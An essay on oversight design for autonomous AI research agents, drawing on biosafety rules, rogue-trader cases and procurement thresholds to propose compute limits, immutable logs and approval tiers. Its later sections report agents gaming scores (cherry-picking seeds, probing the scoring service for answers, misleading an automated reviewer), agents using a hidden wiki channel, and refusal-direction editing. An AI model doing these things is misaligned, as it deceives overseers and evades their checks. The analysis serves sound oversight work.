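Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) record a 90-minute video meeting in January, attended by seven of the thirteen listed members. One registration before the committee involved infection with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, and the minutes list it under III-D, Risk Group 2 and "BSL-2+". Committees use "BSL-2+" informally to mean biosafety level 2 with extra precautions. It isn't one of the four biosafety levels, and the precautions can vary from one institution to another.

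We can't tell from one meeting whether six absences are normal or whether another committee would have classified the same work differently. Public minutes make the comparison possible, since a reader could collect every SARS-CoV-2 registration and check. Accidents are harder to compare because NIH releases incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act, so someone has to know to request them. NIH's proposed rules would require institutions to report any failure to obtain or maintain committee approval, but that requirement doesn't show how common such failures are. The deadlines in the rules also don't show how long researchers actually wait.

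### Changes to US policy since 2024

In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 targeted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous. NIH stopped accepting grant applications for this research and prepared to suspend existing projects, according to its *Implementation Update*. The full policy followed in July 2026. It replaces the 2024 federal policy on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and on dual-use research, which is legitimate work that others could misuse, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

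The new policy also sorts research by what it could lead to, whereas the older frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies can't fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that could do so needs review by a single independent body for the whole government, which should normally answer within 90 days.

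Researchers make the first classification themselves and attest to it in writing. The independent body may audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which the researcher has declared that the proposal isn't dangerous. Without these audits, reviewers would see only the proposals that researchers flagged and would miss any that researchers wrongly declared not dangerous.

The policy also covers unexpected results. If the dengue project has federal funding and the altered virus turns out to spread more easily than the original, the team may have unintentionally done prohibited research. It must then stop immediately and notify its institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

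Sorting by outcome catches pathogens that nobody thought to list, but people disagree about where the boundary lies. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. NIH had already had such a dispute internally. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says that staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that could fall under the definition, then cut the list to those they decided did. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a pause. This is the leadership's account, and the staff may have had good scientific reasons. The two sides disagreed about which projects belonged on the list and who had the right to remove them.

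NIH is trying to replace the Guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, would extend the rules from engineered material to other biological hazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease. It would sort research into three classes. The riskiest would need approval from both NIH and the committee, most other research would need the full committee's approval, and lower-risk research could go to one member or a small group. The comment period ran until October 19, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for that autumn.

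The draft has no notice class. A researcher who can now create a level 1 altered mouse and file the paperwork on the same day would have to wait for at least one committee member to agree. The default would also change, so that research no other class covers would go to the full committee. But minor amendments that now need the committee could go to a single reviewer, who would notify the committee of each approval and could refer difficult cases to it. Approvals would expire after three years at most, and institutions would have to publish their incident reports.

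The draft suggests that a quick decision by one person can replace both notice and some full committee reviews. This is a reason for an AI laboratory to have a tier in which one person approves work before it starts, which the current Guidelines lack. The draft doesn't prove that notice has failed, though, and NIH may still restore it.

### Which features suit AI research

AI laboratories can adopt classes fixed in advance, but they can't define them the way biology does. Biological risk groups are based on long experience of which microbes make people ill and which treatments work, whereas AI researchers have no agreed list of hazardous experiments. A laboratory that asked its agents to flag anything that "could be dangerous" would face the same arguments as the 2026 pathogen policy, over far more cases. It would do better to sort mainly by facts that software can check, such as whether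 an action changes shared code or sends data outside. This method will miss a small, well-contained experiment that unexpectedly produces a dangerous capability, so the laboratory also needs something like the 24-hour rule, with a short list of results that require the agent to stop and tell a named person.

Speed is a larger difference between biological experiments and the decisions of an AI agent, which might make a thousand a day. If a committee spent five minutes on each decision, it would need 56 meetings of 90 minutes to review one agent's day. Biosafety committees avoid this problem by approving protocols instead of individual experiments. An AI laboratory could do the same by approving a line of experiments with a specified data set, sandbox and compute limit. The agent could then run hundreds of tests within those terms, but would need an amendment to go beyond them.

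Biology also has a convenient physical step to which approval can be tied, which is making the organism. The July 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The prohibitions and reviews apply once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. Most AI experiments take place entirely in software, so an AI laboratory has to choose its own trigger for approval and define it as precisely as NIH defines the start of an experiment.

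Giving notice when work starts, instead of waiting for approval, works for AI agents only if someone reads the notice in time. A committee can review a slow, low-hazard biology experiment while it is still running, but an agent's two-hour test will be over before anyone opens the message. That may be fine if nobody else uses the test's output, but notice of a change to the shared data filter is useful only if someone reads it before many jobs have run. An "act and report" rule therefore needs a deadline for reading each report, and few enough reports that a person can meet it.

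Outside members make sense for the small number of decisions that go to an independent body. Commercial secrets are an obstacle, but they do not rule out outside members. The 2026 pathogen policy directs institutions to use safeguards such as non-disclosure agreements when reviewers see sensitive information. However, the requirement for outsiders can be weakened, as that policy only encourages institutions to put community members on their new review panels, whereas the older Guidelines require two outsiders. Deciding whom the outsiders should represent is also harder for an AI committee, because an escaped virus threatens the laboratory's neighbours first, while a flawed model can reach users in every country on the day of its release.

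Biosafety's incentives transfer least well to AI agents. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so she has a personal reason to classify her experiments carefully. An AI agent has no career or grant to lose, so a named person should answer for the class it assigns to its work, and someone independent should audit a random sample of the actions it classed as harmless. Institutions' incentives differ too. NIH can enforce its rules because laboratories want its money, while a privately funded AI company that ignores its own committee loses no grant.

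## Trading limits, the four-eyes principle and rogue traders

Securities trading is much closer to the pace of AI agents than laboratory biology is. A trader may make hundreds of trades a day, and trading software can make thousands a minute. A bank gives each trader a standing limit, an amount of money or risk the trader can use without asking again, and has other people check the results instead of reviewing each trade in advance. Official investigators have examined the worst failures of this system in enough detail for an AI laboratory to learn how its parts fail.

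### How a bank delegates authority

A position limit caps how much a trader or desk may hold. For example, the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), an enforcement decision by the UK's financial regulator at the time, reports that the Swiss bank UBS limited one London desk to net positions of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. A net position is what remains after purchases and sales of similar assets cancel out, while a gross position is their total. A trader who has bought €10 million of shares and sold €9 million of similar ones has a net position of €1 million and a gross position of €19 million.

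Banks also set loss limits, which cap how much a trader or strategy may lose before trading must stop, and counterparty limits, which cap how much the bank would lose if one trading partner failed to pay.

These limits do little if the trader controls the records. Banks therefore separate the front office, which trades, from the back office, which settles trades by exchanging the money and securities. A middle office records trades and checks positions and profits. Before settlement, staff also confirm each trade with the other party, who will object if it never happened. This arrangement follows separation of duties, the rule that whoever takes an action may not also record, check or approve it.

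The four-eyes principle requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect. A bank can have this safeguard without separating trading from settlement, or the reverse. Two traders who approve each other's orders satisfy the four-eyes principle, but if they also settle their own trades, nobody independent will notice a false trade. A separate back office can catch the false trade, but only after the trader has entered it. Trading within a limit usually belongs to the "act and report" approval tier, while a four-eyes check belongs to "one person approves first".

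Software can also check each order before it leaves the bank and reject it if it is too large, too far from the market price or a duplicate. This is the only one of these controls as fast as automated trading.

### One person in both jobs

Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement at Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of the London merchant bank Barings. He made unauthorised bets on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and hid the losses in an error account numbered 88888. The settlement staff who should have questioned the account reported to him. Barings's internal auditors warned in 1994 about his double role, but managers hadn't split the jobs when the bank collapsed.

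Administrators took over the parent company on February 26, 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the loss at £827 million the next day, rising to £927 million by the time the last positions closed. Leeson had traded without authority for more than two years, but a quarter of the losses came on a single day. A weakness in controls can therefore appear to cost little for a long time before it causes a large loss.

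The official inquiry produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the causes it identified included Leeson's concealed trading and a total failure of management (Hansard, 1995). The inquiry had its own separation-of-duties problem, because the Governor of the Bank of England chaired it and the Bank was Barings's lead regulator. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* accuses the inquiry of passing the blame to Leeson and one senior manager at the Bank.

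### Net limits and accepted explanations

Société Générale separated trading from settlement but still lost €4.9 billion to unauthorised trading by Jérôme Kerviel. In the first weeks of January 2008, he bought €49 billion of futures on share indices, nearly 400 times his desk's net limit of €125 million. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's inspectors, found that Kerviel's manager had satisfactorily checked the desk's net position against this limit. The check did not reveal the purchases because Kerviel had entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction. If a trader buys €1 billion of futures and invents a sale of €1 billion, the records show a net position of zero but a gross position of €2 billion.

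The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that hid positions in this way. A gross limit would have exposed the volume, though someone would still have had to work out which trades were real. The bank had drafted a new version of its trading handbook requiring daily checks of both net and gross positions, but hadn't circulated it before discovering the fraud.

Kerviel could hide his invented trades because he knew when each check took place. Staff confirmed trades with a distant start date only a few days before that date, so he cancelled his false ones before they were checked and entered replacements. He recorded others as trades with a subsidiary of the bank, whose books accountants compared with the parent's only once a month. The bank had no control at the time for reviewing cancelled or modified trades as a group.

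His trades still set off alerts. The inspectors counted 74, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. Staff mostly followed their procedures, which meant asking Kerviel for an explanation. He either gave one, sometimes with a forged email, or cancelled the trade, which cleared the alert. On January 8, 2008, an employee asked him about eight very high-risk trades, and later admitted not having understood the answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades the next evening, and the risk staff treated the problem as solved.

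But the accountants who calculated the bank's capital requirements had received a copy of the trading data on January 8, before Kerviel cancelled anything. When they ran the figures a week later, their copy still included the eight trades. The questions that followed led the bank to the hidden position by January 20. The bank took three days to sell it and lost €6.4 billion, partly offset by the €1.5 billion profit Kerviel had concealed from 2007.

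The separation of duties was also weaker in practice than on the organisation chart. Kerviel's desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main account. The bank's rules reserved certain valuation entries for trading assistants, but the software let traders make them too. One assistant, who worked for the operations division and was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel, entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion but couldn't question the assistant during the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts. A separate review by PricewaterhouseCoopers, described in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, found that the bank's resources for support and control hadn't kept up with the level of trading.

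UBS reviewed its own controls in 2008 because of the Kerviel case. The review found weaknesses, including too little willingness to challenge traders, but nothing that someone could exploit systematically over a long period. It suggested looking more closely at exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like ordinary stock). A follow-up in 2010 dropped the suggestion because internal auditors had recently reviewed the desk that traded them. In September 2011, UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader on that desk, had lost $2.3 billion. Investigators later traced his unauthorised trading back to December 2008.

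Adoboli's methods resembled Kerviel's, but UBS's software made one of them particularly easy. He could record a futures trade with a counterparty called "internal", and the system didn't require any other part of the bank to record the opposite side. In August 2011 he also asked finance staff to set aside $1.6 billion of entries in the desk's profit calculations, which they could do while they resolved booking errors. According to the FSA, a junior controller didn't adequately challenge the requests.

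The desk had moved to a new division that April, and a supervisor in the United States had replaced one who sat nearby in London. UBS kept sending the old supervisor the report on late, cancelled and amended fund trades. The equivalent report for futures didn't work until August 26, and then went only to the traders it was meant to monitor.

Between June 23 and July 15, the desk broke its risk limits four times. After one breach, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them to get permission. After two others, nobody took specific action. The desk's revenue had risen from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers never asked how it had grown so fast. The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, and a court sentenced Adoboli to seven years in prison for fraud.

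UBS's operations staff worked in a separate department, but they saw their job as helping traders clear discrepancies. Some may also have been reluctant to challenge the front office because they hoped to work there. An AI laboratory that gives its approvers a target for how quickly they clear agents' requests could likewise lead them to see their job as helping the agents rather than checking them.

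### Raising the limit or changing the measure

JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 came from real trades, not fictitious ones. Its Chief Investment Office built an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man placing the trades the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the bank had lost at least $6.2 billion, and that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

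One limit applied to value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. In January the office's trades helped push the whole bank over this limit for four days, and managers raised it temporarily. The bank then adopted a new model, which the office had developed itself, and the office's measured risk fell by half although it had not cut its positions to match. The new calculation relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and it contained errors.

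A bank may have good reasons to raise a limit or replace a poor model. But if a desk can do either while it is over the limit, the limit stops protecting the bank just when the desk most wants to take more risk. The people who need the change therefore shouldn't approve it.

### No automatic stop

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges, whether for customers or for themselves. The main requirements are:

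- Controls that block orders which would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, counting all their trading together.
- Controls that block orders outside appropriate price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.
- A written description of the controls, and written procedures for supervising them.
- A review at least once a year, with the chief executive certifying that the controls comply.

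The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls, so an error alone doesn't prove a violation. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes controls the agency considered inadequate.

Knight, a large American broker, stopped using a piece of code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had filled the total. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades, without testing whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was filled. In July 2012, for a new service, Knight wrote replacement code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work.

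On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight already had a limit that could have helped, a $2 million cap on the gross position in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nobody had connected it to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and had sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. If those positions had grown steadily and all landed in that account, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. A limit on the firm's net position would have been much weaker, because the net position was only $350 million, about 5%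 of the gross total.

Staff had to watch the main monitoring tool, which didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, technicians tried to fix the live system by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

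The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have averted the event. An automatic limit wouldn't have prevented the missed server, but it would have reduced the loss. Knight lost about 7% of its gross position, so at the same rate, stopping trading at a gross position of $20 million would have meant a loss of around $1.4 million. Knight paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

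### Rules for research agents

These five disasters are useful evidence of how particular controls fail, but we can't learn from them how often the controls work, or how many banks had the same gaps and never suffered for them. Knight is especially relevant because nobody there was hiding anything, so a laboratory could suffer the same kind of failure even if its agents never try to deceive anyone.

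Limits should cover gross as well as net use. If an agent adds 5,000 lines to a shared library and deletes 4,950, the net change is 50 lines, but a reviewer has to review 9,950 changed lines. Compute limits should count all the processor-hours an agent has used, even if it has since released the processors. Limits should also apply to the combined use of all agents working for the same person or team, as the market access rule covers all of a broker's trading. Otherwise, if sixteen agents may each spend $1,000, their user can spend $16,000 without any agent breaking its limit.

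Records of what an agent does should be kept where the agent can't change them. Kerviel could cancel a false trade before anyone confirmed it, but he couldn't delete the record that the accountants already had. A laboratory can get the same protection by having the cluster and code repository write the log and giving the agent read-only access. The log should keep cancelled jobs and reverted changes, because a pattern of reversals may be the only sign that something is wrong. When an agent explains an alert, the reviewer should check the explanation against the log before closing the alert.

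The reports also have to reach the right person. At UBS, two supervisors might each have assumed that the other was reading about the late trades. If a researcher changes teams, the laboratory should pause her agents' "act and report" permissions until someone else accepts responsibility for the reports.

The decision to raise a limit should be separate from approval of the work that would exceed it. Suppose an agent has used its whole budget and says that one more run will settle the question. Its supervisor may be right to approve the run, but the approval should cover only that run. A permanent increase should require a written reason and the agreement of someone who doesn't depend on the result. Any change in how the laboratory measures use, such as no longer counting failed jobs, should meet the same requirements, because it can allow just as much extra use as a higher limit.

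A breach should have consequences even when the result is good. A supervisor at UBS praised a profit that involved a breach, and a researcher could easily do the same when an agent exceeds its permissions and gets an excellent score. Unexpectedly good results also need an explanation, since the earnings Kerviel and Adoboli reported were warning signs.

Hard stops, which halt an action automatically, are necessary where an agent can do too much damage before anyone responds. A rough test is to multiply the rate of loss *r* by the response time *T*. If *r* × *T* is more than the laboratory can accept, human monitoring isn't enough. At Knight's average rate, stopping the system after five minutes would still have meant a loss of about $50 million. An agent that writes to shared storage could delete years of data just as quickly, so the storage system should refuse deletions above a set amount.

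A stop that triggers too easily will interrupt useful work, but pausing an experiment usually does less harm than cutting a broker off from the market. The laboratory should decide in advance who may restart the agent and what they must check. It should also tell staff to disconnect a faulty agent before trying to repair it. Knight's technicians had no clear instructions to do this with their trading system.

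### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the securities in these cases had market prices, so a bank could calculate its loss once it knew its true position. Research losses are much harder to estimate. In the earlier example of the misleading $40 experiment, most of the loss was wasted staff time, and nobody can reliably estimate the loss from a leaked model. A loss limit for agents would mostly measure compute, which may be the least important part of the damage. It makes more sense to limit what software can count, such as the number of shared files an agent changes or the amount of data it sends outside, and leave the rest to human judgment.

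Market prices don't always stop traders from misreporting their results. Adoboli distorted his desk's recorded profits with false entries, and the Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan's traders had valued their positions too favourably. Those banks could eventually compare their figures with what outsiders would pay, but a laboratory has no equivalent market for checking an agent's claims about the value of its findings.

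The four-eyes principle is also harder to apply when the second pair of eyes belongs to another copy of the same model. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they together miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 they miss the full 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. These figures are illustrative. Copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so a document that misleads one copy may well mislead the next.

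Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, as UBS's operations staff showed, and they can fall into approving by habit. A second copy of the agent is still useful for catching slips. If one agent forgot to update the eighth server, a copy with a list of all eight would probably notice, though a short script that compared the servers would be more reliable than either agent. The copy is much less useful for judging whether an experiment's design is sound, because it may make the same mistake for the same reason. The rule that an approver must be a person therefore matters most for such judgments.

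## Launching experiments and spending compute

A research agent's standing limit is usually an amount of compute, just as a trader's is an amount of money or risk. Each experiment the agent launches draws on that amount.

### What a launch commits

The largest expense is usually accelerator hours, meaning time on the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Experiments can also delay colleagues' work, which is easier to miss because the delay doesn't appear in the agent's budget. For example, if an agent submits 500 one-hour jobs to a cluster of 100 processors that runs jobs in order of arrival, a colleague who submits a job just afterwards waits five hours.

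Storage costs continue after the experiment ends. A saved copy of a model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an agent that keeps one copy from each of a thousand runs fills about 8 terabytes. An agent may also call outside services, such as another company's model, which charge by use and receive any data the agent sends.

### Why cost is a poor guide to hazard

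Cheap experiments can be dangerous. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents one processor and about 30 minutes to train a small model with each method the agents proposed. Each run would cost about $1.25 at the earlier illustrative price of $2.50 per processor-hour. Some runs made a model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. One technique the agents used was to edit the model's internal "refusal direction". Someone could presumably reverse the technique to make a model less safe for about the same price.

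The study's two largest experiments tried to make openly available models behave better. Each gave twelve agents eight processors apiece for a week, a total of 16,128 processor-hours, or about $40,000. Each cost over 30,000 times as much as a half-hour run on one processor, but neither seems more hazardous than removing a model's refusals.

A laboratory that relied only on a spending limit would therefore stop the wrong experiments. Laboratories also need to check every job, whatever it costs, for features such as the use of an unreleased model's weights, training on hazardous material or a connection to the internet. The limits below are meant only to control spending.

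### Four limits and 200 agents

A limit per run protects against a single large mistake, such as requesting 1,000 processors instead of 10, but the agent can still launch any number of small runs. A daily limit per agent stops an agent stuck in a loop. A project limit caps the compute a line of work can use, however many agents work on it. A group limit covers all agents that can coordinate by passing each other messages, code or files, even if they belong to different projects.

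Suppose a laboratory has 200 agents investigating the same question and sharing their findings, but has split them evenly across eight projects. Each agent launches four $20 runs a day for five days.

| Limit | Amount | What the agents try to spend | Does it stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | $25 | $20 | No |
| Per agent per day | $100 | $80 | No |
| Per project per week | $12,000 | $10,000 in each project | No |
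| Per coordinating group per week | $20,000 | $80,000 in total | Yes, after 30 hours |

Together the agents spend $16,000 a day, and only the group limit stops them. If all 200 had belonged to one project, the project limit would have stopped them after 18 hours. This can happen without any agent trying to evade the limits, because each can stay within its own limits without knowing what the others have spent.

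Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a single problem, the Navier–Stokes equation. With a daily limit of $100 each, that many agents could spend $1 million a day. The number of agents can also grow during the work if agents can start other agents. A new agent's spending should therefore count toward the limit of the agent that started it. Otherwise, an agent could get around its limit by starting more agents.

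Deciding which agents belong to a group is harder than adding up the group's spending. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Fortune report that OpenAI's agents secretly used a German wiki as a message board, so a list of agents' official communication channels may not include every channel they use. As a backstop, a laboratory can cap the total spending of all its agents.

The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to processors, should also deduct the maximum cost of a run before starting it and return what the run doesn't use. Otherwise, if $500 remains and 200 agents check the balance at the same moment, each may conclude that it can afford a $20 run, and together they commit $4,000. As with the gross limits in trading, the total should include failed and cancelled jobs.

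### Warrants and split purchases

Governments face a similar problem because they let thousands of officials spend public money. In the US federal government, each contracting officer has a warrant, a written appointment that limits which contracts the officer can sign, for example by size.

Purchasing procedures also depend on the size of the purchase. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* gives two main thresholds, both in force since October 1, 2025. An official can make a "micro-purchase" of up to $15,000, generally without asking for competing quotes, and an agency can use simplified procedures for purchases of up to $350,000. The previous thresholds were $10,000 and $250,000. A legislative proposal published by GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, would raise the $350,000 threshold to $500,000.

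The micro-purchase threshold also depends on what the money is for. It falls to $2,000 for construction covered by federal wage rules and rises to $25,000 for domestic purchases that support an emergency response. An AI laboratory could similarly set a lower compute limit for experiments that use sensitive models and a higher one for agents helping to contain an incident.

Thresholds give people a reason to split purchases. An official who wants $40,000 of equipment could place three orders of about $13,300 and treat each as a micro-purchase. Federal rules forbid this. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* guide explains that agencies must not divide a requirement above the simplified threshold merely to use the simplified procedures. The rule applies to the whole requirement, meaning everything the agency needs for a given purpose, rather than to each order.

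The word "merely" makes the ban depend on the buyer's motive, which would be an awkward test for agents. The 200 agents had no plan to split anything, but the laboratory still spent $80,000. A better rule is to add up spending by research question, whatever the reason for dividing the work. The person approving the work would assign an identifier to the question, and each launch would carry that identifier. If agents could create their own identifiers, they could split one question into eight as easily as the official splits an order.

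Compute limits also need a different kind of updating from the US government's thresholds, which rise because inflation reduces what a dollar buys. A dollar has tended to buy more computation over time, so a fixed dollar limit lets agents run larger experiments each year without anyone deciding to allow it. Stating the limit in both dollars and processor-hours makes this less likely, though newer processors also do more in an hour.

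### A research cluster with no cap on hours

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, lends a computing cluster to outside researchers, who may use it only for projects that CAIS staff have approved in advance. An approved project has no limit on processors or processor-hours. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators but needs approval to add more.

Each job has a hard limit of 48 hours. A researcher who needs longer has to ask the staff, who decide case by case. The scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many processors. Lead researchers must report on their progress three times a year to keep their access. Anyone who uses the cluster for work outside the approved directions can be suspended temporarily or permanently.

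The 48-hour job limit keeps access to the cluster fair, but it doesn't cap the total compute a project uses. A job on one processor can use up to 48 processor-hours, while a job on 64 processors can use 3,072. A researcher can also split a longer run across jobs by saving the model's state when time runs out and resuming from it in a new one. This probably matters little with a team of five people who value their access and want to publish, but a project with 200 agents could use the whole cluster for four months before the next progress report. An AI laboratory that copied this policy would need to add a compute budget.

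### Nine agents with $18,000

Two studies connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme tested agents that chose their own experiments within limits. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves.

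The agents' score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's performance, *s* is the strong model's performance after training with the weak model's supervision, and *c* is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The researchers chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and gave each agent a vague starting direction. The agents decided everything else. They proposed hypotheses, designed and launched experiments, analysed the results and chose what to try next, without anyone approving individual runs. Each agent worked in its own sandbox but could share findings and code with the others. The correct answers stayed outside the sandboxes, and agents sent their predictions to a remote service that returned a score. The researchers also kept the logs outside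 so agents couldn't delete them by accident.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and model calls, or $22 per agent-hour.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method also worked on new kinds of task, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. A test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems found no significant improvement. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so nobody has shown whether the 0.97 method would work at that scale.

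The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and used that instead of the weak model's judgments. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a training run's starting conditions, and kept the highest-scoring result. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

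The scoring service did not cap submissions. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the cheating only when it was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. This casts serious doubt on the idea that a tight compute budget will keep agents honest, since agents have as much reason to cheat with a small allowance as with a large one.

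### Approval by software before each run

The August study by Chen and colleagues kept the agents' freedom but added more checks. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if their scores levelled off. The agents chose the training methods and wrote the code, but every method had the same compute budget of half an hour on one processor.

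Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. An automated reviewer read the code and rejected any method that used test data, or training data written by the agent itself or by a larger model. Another checked that the code matched the paper. Any edit to the code required a new review, and the scoring system rejected unapproved methods. No person took part in these approvals, so the agents were still acting alone.

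The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on tests that the agents had never seen. 28 experienced researchers also had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. In a separate test, giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

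The choice of score mattered more than the agents' freedom to spend. One team worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack a model, and its method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two related tests that didn't count towards the team's score, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and worsened the result on the other. In one of the week-long experiments, the highest-scoring model was disqualified under a rule set in advance because it refused too many harmless requests. The best permitted model scored less than half as much.

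A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, in ten it imitated the format of the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer, with some overlap. None of these 39 became the reported method for any failure. The count includes only the attempts that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor and the agents were both versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots.

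### Approving the budget instead of each launch

The August figures are a strong practical argument against requiring a person to approve every small run. Agents tried about 150 methods per failure in at most 48 hours, or one every 19 minutes, day and night. If each approval took ten minutes at the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers, it would cost $25 to authorise $1.25 of processor time. Approving all 1,601 methods would cost about $40,000, compared with about $2,000 for the training and at most $9,600 for the agents' running time, at the study's estimate of $4 an hour.

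Requiring approval at each step may also make the research worse. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could choose their own steps. The freer agents tested ideas using little compute before committing to full training, while the fixed workflow made agents start full training too early. This finding comes from development logs rather than a controlled experiment, and neither study compared letting agents launch experiments freely with requiring human approval for each one.

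Both studies are therefore reasonable evidence for the approach borrowed from biosafety protocols, where a person approves a line of experiments and its budget, and the agents launch the small runs alone. They are weaker evidence for research without a clear score. The April team chose its problem because software could grade the results, and Anthropic concludes that people still need to inspect both results and methods. A budget limits the money wasted on a bad method, but a laboratory could still wrongly believe that the method worked.

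Releasing a large budget in stages can reduce waste. In the week-long experiment on a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions didn't improve on it. Those 80 hours used 7,680 processor-hours, or about $19,000 at the illustrative price. But in the parallel experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' results improved only slightly between the first day and the third, and they found their best method on the last day. If a rule had stopped the work after a day of little progress, they might not have found it. When progress stalls, asking a person whether to continue makes more sense than stopping automatically. Large training runs need their own approval, even when the money is available.

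### Reporting the compute that agents control

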